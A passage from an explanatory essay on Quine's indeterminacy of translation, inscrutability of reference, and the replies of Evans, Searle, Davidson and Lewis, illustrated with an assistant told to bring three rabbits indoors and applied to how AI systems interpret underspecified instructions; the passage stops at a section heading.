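# Indeterminacy of translation, reference magnetism and what underspecified instructions mean

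## In what ways can an instruction leave its meaning open?

The American philosopher W. V. Quine set out the indeterminacy of translation in *Word and Object* (1960). This is the thesis that everything a speaker does, and would do in other circumstances, is compatible with rival accounts of what the speaker's words mean. Reference magnetism, a view associated mainly with David Lewis, is a reply to arguments of this kind. It holds that some things are better suited than others to be what a word refers to, because they mark real similarities in the world. This dispute in the philosophy of language has also turned up in work on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people intend, because people mostly tell such systems what they want in words.

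Suppose the owner of some rabbits tells a household assistant, who could be a robot or a lodger, "Bring the three rabbits indoors before dark." The owner is the principal, the person or body whose instructions the assistant has the job of carrying out. The order is about as plain as an order can be, but it still leaves a good deal open.

### Gaps that an answer would close

Suppose the household keeps three rabbits in a garden hutch and three more in the kitchen. If "indoors" goes with the verb, the principal wants the garden rabbits brought in. If it goes with the noun, the principal may be standing in the garden and asking for "the three rabbits indoors", meaning the ones in the kitchen. The instruction is ambiguous, which means that it has more than one legitimate meaning in the language. The ambiguity here comes from grammar, but it can also come from vocabulary, as with the word "bat".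 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ambiguity* (2011) includes the word "legitimate" because a sign could in principle bear almost any interpretation, and ambiguity covers only the ones that the language itself supplies.

With five rabbits in a hutch, the assistant would also have to work out which three were meant, but for a different reason. The phrase would then have a single meaning, and which animals it referred to would depend on the setting, much as "I" has a single meaning but refers to whoever is speaking. Philosophers call this context sensitivity. In practice, the assistant looks around in both cases and asks if that doesn't settle the question.

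"Dark" is harder to pin down. It is dark at midnight and not at noon, but for some minutes in between, a competent speaker with a clear view of the sky could not say either way. A word is vague when it has borderline cases like these, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The principal can reduce the vagueness by naming a time. Some may remain, for example about whether a rabbit is indoors at half past eight if its hind legs are still on the doorstep, but not enough to matter.

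Suppose one of the rabbits is ill. Should the assistant bring it in with the others, put it in a separate room, or leave it in the hutch and call the vet? No word in the order is ambiguous or vague on this point. The principal just didn't think of it. An instruction is underspecified when it leaves open something the principal could settle if asked. Here the principal would settle it by adding a conditional order, "If one is ill, keep it apart." On this broad definition, the ambiguity and the vagueness are cases of underspecification too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word more narrowly, for a sentence that has one clear meaning but omits a detail, as when someone with three sisters says they are visiting "one of my sisters".

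A listener can fill in many omissions from the setting without asking. The same entry gives the example of a customer who orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked. The customer will be annoyed to get it raw in a restaurant, but not at a butcher's. Knowing when to rely on the setting and when to ask is a practical skill, which benchmarks of underspecified tasks try to measure in AI systems.

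General rules for AI systems have similar gaps. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces them to two sources. People write rules that are underspecified, vague or inconsistent, and even a well-formed rule is interpreted differently in different contexts. Developers then train the system on the inconsistent results.

Badea and Artus (2021) argue in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* that even a patient principal could not close every gap in an instruction by answering questions. Their Interpretation Problem is that any rule or goal has an infinite, or at least unspecifiable, number of interpretations, some of which fit the rule but would horrify the person who gave it. They take this to illustrate a claim from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application, and they infer that more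 precise rules will not solve the problem. Their best example is the flying wedge in American football, in which players linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field together. The rules did not prohibit the wedge, and they did not mention skill or flair, but the sport's rule-makers outlawed it because it was dangerous and dull to watch.

The football example supports part of their claim. Nobody could have listed the flying wedge in advance, and no finite set of questions will cover everything a clever assistant might come up with. But nobody in the story doubted what "ball" referred to, and a rule change dealt with the wedge once it had appeared. Football therefore illustrates an endless supply of ordinary gaps, each of which someone could close once they found it. Whether the words used to close them have a settled meaning is a separate and much more radical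 question.

### From words to satisfaction conditions

The reference of a name is the thing it stands for. The extension of a predicate such as "is a rabbit" is the collection of things it is true of. Together, reference and extension determine a sentence's truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. This is how the meaning of a single word affects the truth of a whole sentence in the standard picture, which *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes. For example, if "Clover" refers to Clover, and "is indoors" is true of just those things that are indoors, then "Clover is indoors" is true if and only if Clover is indoors.

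That sounds empty only because the sentence and its description are both in English. An English reader would learn something from a theory of the same form for French, written in English, because it would use "red" to give the condition that a thing must meet for "rouge" to be true of it. Boisvert and Ludwig (2008), in *Semantics for Nondeclaratives*, build a miniature theory of this kind with two names, "Caesar" and "Brutus", two predicates, and rules for "I", "and", "not" and "for all". Its eleven axioms imply that "Brutus stabbed Caesar" is true, relative to an occasion of utterance, if and only if Brutus stabs Caesar at some time before that occasion.

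Orders have satisfaction conditions, the circumstances in which they count as carried out, but are neither true nor false. Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, calls the corresponding content of an imperative its realization conditions. For Boisvert and Ludwig, orders differ from statements in their direction of fit. A statement is meant to match the world, while an order is meant to get someone to make the world match it. Boisvert and Ludwig add that a lucky accident doesn't count as obeying. If the rabbits hop in through an open door at sunset, they are indoors before dark, but the assistant has not obeyed the order. To obey it, the assistant has to bring them in with the intention of carrying out the order.

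Boisvert and Ludwig also hold that orders and statements share the same underlying semantics, and the application to AI depends on something like this being right. "Rabbits" has the same extension in "Bring the three rabbits indoors" as in "The three rabbits are indoors", so an argument that nothing settles the extension of "rabbit" in statements also applies to orders.

A reference scheme assigns an object to each name in a language and an extension to each predicate, as the lines about Clover did for one sentence. Metasemantics is the theory of what makes words mean what they mean, and so of what makes a particular reference scheme the right one for a given speaker. A reference scheme may record that "rabbit" is true of rabbits, but a metasemantic theory has to explain which facts about English speakers, their history or their surroundings make it so.

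Externalist theories of reference look for those facts outside the speaker's head. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) recounts how people can refer to things they have never seen, because reference can pass from person to person through testimony, schooling and books. It also discusses Koch's proposal that text from a large language model can inherit reference from its training data, at least for proper names and some other terms. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the view in its title. That dispute is about the model's words, but the rabbit order raises a different question because its words are the principal's. Even if an assistant's own speech were meaningless, one could still ask what the principal's word "rabbits" referred to.

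### Missing evidence and missing facts

A word's meaning is underdetermined when the evidence so far fits two hypotheses about it equally well, even though one of them may be true. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues described an image classifier trained on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow. The pictures fitted "wolf" and "snowy scene" equally well, and the classifier came to attach the label "wolf" to the snow. There was still a right answer, because the label stood for wolves, and a photograph of a wolf on grass would have exposed the mistake.

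Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that no fact makes any one of the rival hypotheses the true one. If a novelist never mentions how many whiskers a rabbit in the story has, there is no fact about the number for more evidence to reveal. Quine thought translation is like this. On his view, a linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past could translate it as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part", and no fact would make either translation the correct one. A photograph of a rabbit wouldn't help, because wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached parts of it. George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, says the doctrine denies that there is a unique correct way to understand the sentences of another's language. When the truth conditions of whole sentences are fixed and only the reference of single words is open, the indeterminacy is called the inscrutability of reference.

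Saul Kripke found an argument for a similar conclusion in Wittgenstein's remarks on rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* summarises that conclusion as the claim that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life constitutes what she means by her words.

Two hypotheses might agree about every possible observation while only one of them is true. Evidence would then never settle which one, but there would still be a fact of the matter. So to move from "no test could distinguish these translations" to "there is no fact about which is right", Quine needs a reason to think that there are no facts about meaning beyond those the observable facts settle. Much of the later argument is about whether he has one.

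Asking the principal settles which three rabbits are meant, but not whether "rabbits" means rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. The principal would answer "rabbits, obviously", so the answer depends on the same word whose meaning is in dispute.

### How the problem came to be applied to AI

The application has two main starting points, both from 2024, one drawing on Quine and the other on Wittgenstein. The first, *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), retells Quine's story of the linguist, concludes that language "fundamentally underdetermines meaning", and warns that a chatbot's fluent English doesn't prove that it has its users' concepts. A formal forerunner, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), studied inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine infers what people want from what they do.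 It showed that a machine that ignores the concepts a person is using can go systematically wrong about that person's values.

The warning is sensible, but Quine is an odd authority to cite for it. Rane and colleagues write that he posits infinitely many possible referents for the linguist's word. *Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (2014) had already pointed out that he never explicitly says so. He was concerned that some candidates always apply in exactly the same situations as the ordinary one. In the AI failures that Rane and colleagues list, including the wolf classifier, what the system learned and the ordinary meaning apply in different situations, which is how people noticed the failures. Their remedy is to align the conceptual structure behind the words. That presupposes a fact about which concept the human has, and the indeterminacy thesis at full strength puts that fact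 in doubt.

In 2024, the philosophers Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya applied Wittgenstein to alignment. They argued that a rule does not determine how it is applied, and that people follow rules in similar ways because they share training, social groups and a culture. They knew of no earlier work connecting Wittgenstein with AI safety, though Badea and Artus had made a closely related argument three years earlier.

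Later writers have taken up both lines, mostly repeating the confusion between missing evidence and missing facts. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (published in English in 2026), treats the wolf classifier as a machine facing the inscrutability of reference, but its problem was a bad set of photographs. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) comes closer when it equates Quine's indeterminacy with non-identifiability, where the same observations are compatible with different things to be estimated. More data of the same kind need not fix that. But a quantity that the data cannot identify may still have a true value, so non-identifiability is permanent underdetermination and falls short of what Quine asserted.

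*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes the Wittgensteinian point that a user and a model may both say "fairness" but apply different criteria for it, a difference that further conversation might reveal. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) is closer to Kripke. It starts from the point that a finite history of use does not determine a general rule, and asks what would justify assuming that untested cases resemble the tested ones. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reverses the problem by asking how to interpret the AI system itself, working out its beliefs and desires from facts about its computations and surroundings.

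*Yet another way to think about the alignment problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, originally included a paragraph on Quine. A reader objected that his kind of indeterminacy has no effect on outward behavior. The author agreed that it had no tangible bearing on alignment, beyond ruling out complete certainty, and deleted the paragraph. The objection is a good one, because if two readings of "rabbits" lead an assistant to act in exactly the same way, it is not obvious why a principal should care which reading is correct, or whether either is.

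Some suspect that questions about meaning are really questions about norms. Philosophers call the general thesis the normativity of meaning, which holds that meaning something by a word essentially involves what one ought to do. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) follows Wittgenstein in holding that a machine can produce outputs that match the pattern of addition without following the rule, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. If meaning also depends on such a practice, then someone who asks what "rabbits" picks out may already be asking how one ought to use the word.

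This leaves two questions. Once every ordinary gap in the order is closed, does anything determine what the principal's words refer to? And is that a question about norms, or would it remain even if meaning had nothing to do with what anyone ought to do?

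## How does Quine argue that all behaviour leaves translation open?

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist living among speakers of a language that no outsider has ever learned. The linguist has no interpreter, dictionary or related language to draw on, and so must work out what the speakers mean from their observable behaviour alone. Quine calls this task radical translation.

### What the linguist can establish

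A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. Listening alone is of limited use for testing that guess. Suppose the language has one-word sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Speakers volunteer them one at a time, so a linguist who only listened would never learn that the person who said "Rabbit" would also have agreed to "Animal". The linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many different situations and note whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither.

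The linguist has to work out which responses are assent and which are dissent. Gestures are a poor guide, because they differ from place to place. Quine supposes that the usual answers are "Evet" and "Yok". The linguist repeats the speakers' remarks back to them, and the word they usually answer with is probably "yes", since people tend to agree with what they have just said. If later translations go badly, the linguist can revise the guess.

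The questioning measures what Quine calls the stimulus meaning of a sentence for a speaker. Its affirmative half is the class of all stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent, and its negative half is the class of those that would prompt dissent. A visual stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eyes over a short period. Quine defines it by the light rather than the rabbit because a convincing fake rabbit would get the same answer. A stimulation *s* belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning only if there is another stimulation *s′* such that the speaker would dissent after *s′* and then assent after *s*. This condition excludes stimulations that don't prompt the answer. For example, a speaker who believes that a neighbour is away tracking a giraffe will say so all day, whatever is in view.

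The definition covers what speakers would do as well as what they have done, so the linguist can't settle the matter by doing more fieldwork. Quine in effect assumes that the linguist already has the complete results. These results aren't a perfect record of meaning, because they also reflect what speakers know about the world. Quine imagines a local fly that hangs around rabbits. Speakers who spot the fly might say "Gavagai" at a vague movement in the grass, when the linguist would not yet say "Rabbit". But Quine's argument doesn't depend on mismatches like this one.

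The linguist can also identify some logical words. An expression works as "not" if adding it to a short sentence turns assent into dissent and vice versa, and similar tests identify "and" and "or". Further questioning shows which sentences a speaker would accept whatever happened, and which pairs of sentences have the same stimulus meaning for that speaker. To translate anything else, the linguist has to go beyond the evidence.

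### How "three rabbits" can become talk of rabbit parts

Matching the sentence "Gavagai" with the sentence "Rabbit" doesn't show what the word "gavagai" is true of. It could be true of rabbits, undetached rabbit parts, or brief stages in the lives of rabbits. It could even be a name for the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, or for the abstract property of rabbithood. The same stimulations would prompt assent in every case, and pointing at a rabbit wouldn't distinguish between them either.

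The obvious next step is to ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that one?" or "Is there one gavagai here or two?", but the linguist needs the local equivalents of "same", "one", "another" and the plural to ask this. None of these has its own stimulus meaning to test, so the linguist has to divide the sentences already translated into parts, guess each part's function, and match the parts with English words and constructions. Quine calls these pairings analytical hypotheses. A complete set of them forms a translation manual, a dictionary and grammar that together give an English translation for every sentence of the language.

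Quine illustrates this freedom with rabbit stages, but undetached rabbit parts work the same way. Suppose the speakers have a phrase, "ipu", that an ordinary manual translates as "is the same as". A deviant manual translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" and compensates by translating "ipu" differently.

| In the speakers' language | Ordinary manual | Deviant manual |
|---|---|---|
| gavagai | rabbit | undetached rabbit part |
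| ipu | is the same as | belongs to the same rabbit as |
| another gavagai | a rabbit that is not the same as this one | an undetached rabbit part that does not belong to the same rabbit as this one |
| gavagai, in the plural | rabbits, not all the same | undetached rabbit parts, not all belonging to the same rabbit |
| three gavagai | three rabbits, no two the same | three undetached rabbit parts, no two belonging to the same rabbit |

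The linguist now points to a rabbit's ear, then to its tail, and asks whether this gavagai is ipu that one. The speaker says yes. On the ordinary manual, the speaker has agreed that the linguist pointed to the same rabbit both times, and on the deviant manual, that the ear and the tail belong to the same rabbit. If the linguist points to the ears of two different rabbits, the speaker says no, and the answer is again correct on both manuals.

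Counting works too, although three rabbits have far more than three parts. There are at least three rabbits on the lawn exactly when there are three undetached rabbit parts there of which no two belong to the same rabbit, for example one ear from each. To say that there are exactly three, a speaker adds that every gavagai on the lawn is ipu one of those three. On the deviant manual, this means that every rabbit part on the lawn belongs to the same rabbit as one of those three parts, which is true exactly when there are no other rabbits on the lawn.

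The same manual turns the household order from the previous section, "Bring the three rabbits indoors before dark," into an order to bring in three undetached rabbit parts, no two of them from the same rabbit. The assistant can't comply by cutting off three ears, because they would then be detached. It might try holding each rabbit halfway through the door, with its ears inside and its legs outside. To rule that out, the deviant manual has to translate "indoors" as "belonging to a rabbit that is indoors". Changing the translation of one word therefore requires changing the translation of others, and Quine claims that the translator can always make the further changes needed.

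### Words and whole sentences

Ten years later, in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine (1970) complained that readers took "gavagai" to be the basis of his doctrine and hoped to refute the doctrine by solving the example. The paper separates two theses that the story had run together. "Gavagai" illustrates only the inscrutability of reference, since the two manuals differ on what the word is true of but not on when the sentence is correct. The indeterminacy of translation, in its strict sense, is the thesis that two manuals can both fit everything speakers would say and still translate the same whole sentence into English sentences that are not even loosely equivalent.

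The argument for the inscrutability of reference is the one about "same" and "another". What a word is true of depends on how one translates the apparatus of individuation, the words and constructions that a language uses to tell things apart and count them, and there is more than one way to translate it. Quine thought that this left little room for debate. His real-life example was a Japanese phrase for "five oxen", which contains a numeral, a word for oxen and a classifier, a particle used in counting animals. One can analyse the phrase in two ways, and it means five oxen on both. One can attach the classifier to the numeral, to make a special form of "five" for animals, and take the noun to be true of each ox. Or one can treat the noun as a mass term like "cattle", and attach the classifier to it to get "head of cattle".

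Quine's argument about whole sentences starts from physics. He imagines attaching every possible place and time to every sentence that could report an observable event, whether or not anyone was there to look. Each resulting sentence is either true or false. Quine expects many readers to agree that even a complete record of which ones are true would not settle which physical theory is true. Two theories, A and B, could contradict each other but fit the whole record equally well.

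Suppose a linguist has to translate the work of a foreign physicist. The linguist can match up the observation sentences of the two languages. Translating the theoretical sentences requires analytical hypotheses, which are ultimately justified by the fact that the observation sentences they imply match up. But observation sentences don't settle the choice between A and B, so the linguist may be able to translate the physicist as believing either one.

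Quine asks the reader to imagine that the two translations work about equally well, each slightly roundabout in different places, though one could turn out to be much simpler than the other, or both could be hopelessly roundabout. The linguist can't choose between them by showing the physicist new data, because theories A and B predict the same data. Asking which theory the physicist holds won't help either, since the linguist would have to translate the answer.

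The scope of this argument depends on how much of physics one thinks the observations leave open. Someone who thinks they leave open only the most abstract theory has to accept indeterminacy only in the translation of that theory. Quine thought they also leave open ordinary claims about ordinary bodies, but he didn't ask everyone to agree with him about that.

The argument for whole sentences is less secure than the argument for words. Quine imagines the evenly balanced case but never produced two complete manuals that fit it, which, as he had explained in *Word and Object*, would mean translating an entire language twice. The closest the 1970 paper comes to a worked case is an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, the formula "3 ∈ 5", which says that 3 is a member of 5. Mathematicians can treat numbers as sets in more than one way. John von Neumann identified each number with the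 set of all smaller numbers, which makes the formula true. Ernst Zermelo identified each number after zero with the set whose only member is the number before it, which makes the formula false, because the only member of 5 is then 4. But nobody who merely counts things has any use for "3 ∈ 5", and Quine concedes that it is nonsense until somebody chooses a way of turning numbers into sets. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, concluded that nobody had given a good argument for or against the sentence thesis, and suspected that there was not very much indeterminacy in fact.

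### Why no fact, and not just too little evidence?

So far the argument shows at most that behaviour cannot decide between the manuals. *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2005) presents the further claim, that there is no fact about which manual is right, as the more striking half of the thesis. Quine does not make the same claim about physics, where he holds that the world is one way or the other even if theories A and B both fit all possible observations.

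Quine treats translation differently because its indeterminacy is, in his word, "additional". Suppose we settle on A as the true physics. We have then settled, as far as physics can, what every particle is doing, including those in the foreign physicist's brain. According to Quine, we can still translate the physicist as believing either A or B. Once we have chosen a theory of what the world is like, no further fact could make one translation manual right and the other wrong.

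The argument depends on a view of what claims about reference are. George contrasts them, on Quine's behalf, with claims about paternity. Whether a man is a child's father depends on a natural relation between them, which may hold even if nobody can prove it. If reference were a relation like that, translation manuals that fitted the evidence equally well could still differ in truth. For Quine, saying that "gavagai" refers to rabbits is only adopting a manual that pairs it with our word "rabbit", so if several manuals do everything a manual is supposed to do, it makes no sense to ask which is really right. George points out that Quine assumes this view more than he argues for it. Someone who thinks that reference is a natural relation can therefore accept every step of the linguist's story and reject the conclusion.

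George also finds a difficulty in the evidence itself. The manuals are supposed to fit the facts about assent, so those facts must hold whichever manual is correct. Quine therefore has to explain what makes a noise or gesture an act of assent. He can't appeal to inner agreement, because he wants only public evidence, or to a particular pattern of muscle activity, because that differs from person to person. A linguist can find assent by echoing a speaker's remarks, but this doesn't explain what assent is. If assent is whatever a correct manual translates as "yes", the account is circular, because a manual is correct only if it fits the facts about assent. George concludes that Quine never managed to state his thesis on his own terms. This objection doesn't remove the linguist's puzzle about rabbits and parts, but it undermines the claim to have compared the manuals with a complete and neutral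 body of evidence.

### Chomsky, Evans and Searle

Noam Chomsky objected in *Quine's Empirical Assumptions* (1968) that Quine had found nothing special about translation, since every interesting theory goes beyond its evidence and linguistics is no worse off than physics. Yoes records a version of the complaint which holds that, because Quine himself had attacked the idea that science must reduce its theoretical terms to observations, he should accept "meaning" as a respectable theoretical term like any other.

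Quine replies that the indeterminacy remains after we have chosen our physics. This distinguishes it from ordinary underdetermination, provided that the two manuals are compatible with all the same physical facts. Chomsky had no reason to grant that, because he thought that linguists study a real system in the speaker's mind, and a finished science of that system might favour one manual. Quine answers that we shouldn't expect a separate brain mechanism for every distinction we can draw in everyday talk about the mind. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the distinction between the two manuals lacks one. Kripke's sceptic takes up this open question, and allows appeal to every fact about a speaker's mind as well as behaviour.

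Gareth Evans, in *Identity and Predication* (1975), looked at how words combine. Suppose speakers assent to "white gavagai" when they see a white rabbit, but not when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" were true of undetached rabbit parts and the other word meant "white", they should assent both times, because the foot is a white undetached rabbit part. A translator who favours rabbit parts can retranslate the other word as "belonging to a white rabbit". But speakers also use that word for white huts and white eggs, where the new translation makes no sense. Evans's aim is to explain how speakers understand new combinations of familiar words, which takes more than matching sentences with translations. Taking "gavagai" to be true of whole rabbits explains this with one meaning for "white", while the rabbit-part translation needs at least two.

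Quine had allowed for manuals that translate a word differently in different contexts. He also had a general answer to proposals for settling the reference of "gavagai". Such proposals may show which analytical hypotheses work out most naturally, but he saw no real difference between saying that the choice was never open and saying that we have found a practical reason for making it. This is hard to accept as an answer to Evans, because elsewhere in science people treat the simplest explanation of an ability as evidence of what the ability consists in. A Quinean does better to give up translating "gavagai" in terms of rabbit parts and instead reinterpret every name and predicate together by swapping objects one for one. This permuted scheme gives "white" only one new meaning, and Evans's example does not exclude it.

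In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987), John Searle objected that he knew perfectly well that by "rabbit" he meant a rabbit and not an undetached rabbit part. He thought that if Quine's view of the evidence left no room for that difference, this was a reason to reject the view.

Quine can account for some of what Searle knows. English speakers will deny that every undetached rabbit part is a rabbit, and Quine uses answers of this kind to tell terms apart within a single language. So "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" are different terms in Searle's English, and any acceptable manual has to translate them differently. Quine also considers bilinguals, who may feel they can see which sentences in their two languages match. He grants that each may have a private scheme of correlation in the nerves. But another bilingual could have a conflicting scheme and speak each language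 in exactly the same way, differing only in how they translated between the two. Feeling that a translation is correct would therefore not show which bilingual was right.

### Taking one's own words at face value

Quine never denied that his word "rabbit" referred to rabbits, but he also thought that another English speaker, in exactly the same position, could correctly be translated as referring to something else. George reconciles these views by pointing out that anyone who asks what a word refers to has to use some language to ask it, and cannot at the same time treat that language as needing translation. For a speaker of English, "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" is as trivial as "'Rabbits are herbivores' is true if and only if rabbits are herbivores."

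Speakers can raise a serious question about their own words by treating them as foreign, but then they need another language to translate them into, whose words they take for granted. They could repeat this indefinitely without reaching a position outside all languages. Quine advises them to stop at the beginning, by acquiescing in the home language and taking its words at face value.

People usually interpret other speakers of their own language by what Quine calls homophonic translation, in which each word translates as itself. An English-speaking assistant who hears "rabbits" takes the principal to be talking about rabbits. Someone "perverse and ingenious" could devise another translation manual for a neighbour's English, one that attributes extraordinary opinions to the neighbour without conflicting with anything the neighbour would ever say, but people have no reason to go to the trouble.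 They depart from homophonic translation when it makes somebody sound absurd. If a person answers a question with "Yes and no", listeners assume that the question has two senses, because that is more likely than the person believing a contradiction.

This advice lets us carry on talking, but it probably wouldn't satisfy Searle. Any speaker can truthfully say "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" in their own language, including one whom an outsider translates as talking about rabbit parts. So the sentence can't express the special knowledge that Searle claimed to have. Either he knows something more about his own meaning, and needs to explain what it is, or there is nothing more to know. Quine's argument alone doesn't rule out the first possibility.

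### Children learn words anyway

Children learn tens of thousands of words, which can make the problem look artificial. In *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, Richard Blythe, Andrew Smith and Kenny Smith explain how this could be possible even if every use of a word suggested infinitely many meanings. They model an ideal learner who hears a word repeatedly. Each time, a set of possible meanings comes to mind, and the learner keeps only those that have come to mind every time. The learner has learned the word when only one meaning is left.

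They begin with two assumptions. The true meaning always comes to mind, and every wrong meaning has some chance of not coming to mind. If a wrong meaning comes to mind with probability *a* on each occasion, independently of the others, it survives *t* occasions with probability *a* to the power *t*. This shrinks towards zero for each wrong meaning taken singly. With infinitely many of them, that isn't enough, because there may always be some survivor further down the list. The learner is sure to succeed in a finite time, to any required degree of confidence short of certainty, if and only if the sum of the survival probabilities also goes to zero as *t* grows. (When meanings are not independent, the same condition holds for a suitably adjusted probability.)

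The learner therefore needs some ranking of wrong meanings by plausibility, but the ranking can be very weak. Blythe and his co-authors let the *m*-th most plausible wrong meaning come to mind with probability *c*/*m*^γ, where *c* is less than 1 and γ is any positive number. In their simulations *c* was 0.99 and γ was 0.01, so the most plausible wrong meaning comes to mind 99 per cent of the time and the millionth about 86 per cent of the time. The learner succeeds even if the list is infinite and, on average, infinitely many meanings come to mind on each occasion. How long this takes depends almost entirely on the most plausible wrong meaning. Their approximation for the number of occasions needed is ln ε/ln *c*, where ε is the failure rate, which gives about 460 occasions for 99 per cent of learners to succeed.

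A ranking is too weak to meet the condition if its probabilities fall off only logarithmically. The learning time is then formally infinite, although in one such case the failure would appear only with about 10¹⁸ or more possible meanings. The first assumption is not necessary. A learner who counts how often each meaning has come to mind can succeed even if the true meaning usually doesn't come to mind, as long as it does so more often than any other in the long run.

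The second assumption is the one that matters for Quine. A learner who thought of both rabbits and undetached rabbit parts every time could never eliminate either. Blythe and his co-authors accept this, and say that the learner has to find "rabbit" more plausible to begin with. In their model, a learner eliminates "undetached rabbit part" because it failed to come to mind on some occasion, not because anything the speaker said or did then counted against it.

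Success in the model also means arriving at the true meaning, which the modellers specify in advance. They had to do that to study learning, so their result can't show that there is a true meaning. If a community of children found rabbit parts a more plausible meaning for a word than rabbits, and interpreted "same" and "another" to match, they would grow up to say the same things in the same situations as everyone else. An observer could describe either community as having learned the word.

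Quine could accept all of this. He thought that children must find some stimulations more alike than others before they learn any words, since otherwise a dozen lessons with red things would not prepare them for a thirteenth. He also expected linguists to assume that a short word stands for a conspicuous whole rather than its parts, and objected only if they mistook this working rule for "a substantive law of speech behavior". A preference for rabbits over rabbit parts explains how people come to use a word the same way. It would help settle what the word refers to only if, as Lewis proposed, being the more natural candidate were part of what makes something the referent.

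## Would facts beyond behaviour settle what words refer to?

Quine allowed his linguist only behavioural evidence, so one way to resist his argument is to consider more facts. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher who took up Quine's problem, kept the behavioural evidence but added a principle about what people are likely to believe. David Lewis allowed every physical fact about the speaker. Saul Kripke's sceptic also allows the contents of the speaker's mind, and still finds nothing that makes a word mean one thing rather than another.

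### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson called his version of the task radical interpretation. His interpreter looks for a theory whose axioms about words imply the truth conditions of every sentence, rather than a translation manual. Boisvert and Ludwig's theory for "Caesar" and "Brutus" is a miniature example. The evidence is which sentences the speakers hold true, and when. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, uses a toy language with the name "Asa" and the predicate "runs". If speakers hold "Asa runs" true just when Asa runs, the interpreter looks for a theory that implies that "Asa runs" is true if and only if Asa runs.

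This step from what speakers hold true to what is true needs a further assumption. People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. If the interpreter could credit them with any beliefs, "Asa runs" might mean that Asa is asleep, and the speakers might always be wrong about whether she is. The principle of charity rules this out by requiring an interpretation to make the speakers largely truthful or reasonable. It also rules out taking "Asa" to refer to Beth while "runs" keeps its usual meaning, because speakers would then keep saying that Beth was running when she was sitting down.

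Charity doesn't exclude an interpretation that changes both words together. Suppose that everyone has one best friend, that no two people share one, and that Asa's best friend is Beth. An interpreter could take "Asa" to refer to Beth, and "runs" to be true of anyone who is a runner's best friend. "Asa runs" is still true exactly when Asa runs, so the speakers are just as truthful under this interpretation.

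Davidson accepted the consequence that there is no fact about whether "Asa" refers to Asa. He could accept it because he thought the only use of assigning referents to words is to work out when sentences are true, so two theories that agree about that serve equally well. For example, a language with ten names and ten predicates has a hundred simple sentences, and a theory can cover them with twenty axioms about words instead of a hundred about sentences. Davidson rejected what Williams calls the building-block approach, which starts by finding some physical relation between each word and what it stands for, and works up from there to sentences. Williams has some sympathy with Davidson's pessimism about this approach. It is hard enough to find such a relation for the names of ordinary objects, and the approach also needs one for numbers, for things too small to see, and for words like "not"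 and "every".

The result is hard to state because the two theories seem to contradict each other about what "Asa" refers to. Davidson suggested that "English" picks out a cluster of languages, each with its own reference scheme. Williams objects that the speakers' behaviour and surroundings are the same for every language in the cluster, which leaves unexplained why "Asa" refers to Asa in one and to Beth in another. He thinks Davidson might have done better to treat a theory of reference as a tool for interpreting people, which can be useful without being true.

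### Lewis and the facts about Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl. These facts include the position and charge of each particle in his body, his whole physical history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. From them, the investigator must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis says the investigator only dramatises the problem, which is how the physical facts determine the facts about what Karl believes, wants and means, whether or not anyone could discover them.

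He proposes six constraints, all drawn from common sense. Under his principle of charity, Karl need not agree with us, but we should assign him roughly the beliefs we would have formed on his evidence, including our mistakes, and roughly the desires our basic values would have produced in someone with those beliefs. A rationalization principle requires that these beliefs and desires give Karl good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, they should make raising it a good idea. A principle of truthfulness connects these attitudes with language. If Karl's word "Ionlay!" is true when a lion is present, he should want to say it only then, and expect others to do the same. The remaining principles require a reasonably simple grammar, a match between what Karl believes and what he is disposed to say, and a match between his beliefs as he would express them and as we would.

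Lewis prefers to settle Karl's beliefs and desires from everything Karl does before working out what his sentences mean. He thought that Davidson's problem might be badly indeterminate on its own, because it leaves out the principle of truthfulness and doesn't use Karl's behaviour to constrain what he believes. Lewis later came to think that he had isolated Karl too much, and says in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) that he had put the problem in an "unduly individualistic way".

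Even with all these facts, Lewis thought it "hopeless to deny" that the truth conditions of whole sentences leave the meanings of single words open. He also expected some indeterminacy where no interpretation fits Karl perfectly and several compromises are equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he would not accept that two perfect interpretations could disagree about what Karl believed or wanted, or about when his sentences were true. If anyone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he would conclude that philosophers hadn't found all the constraints. Lewis introduces this view with the word "Credo" ("I believe") and offers no argument that the missing constraints exist.

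### Swapping every referent at once

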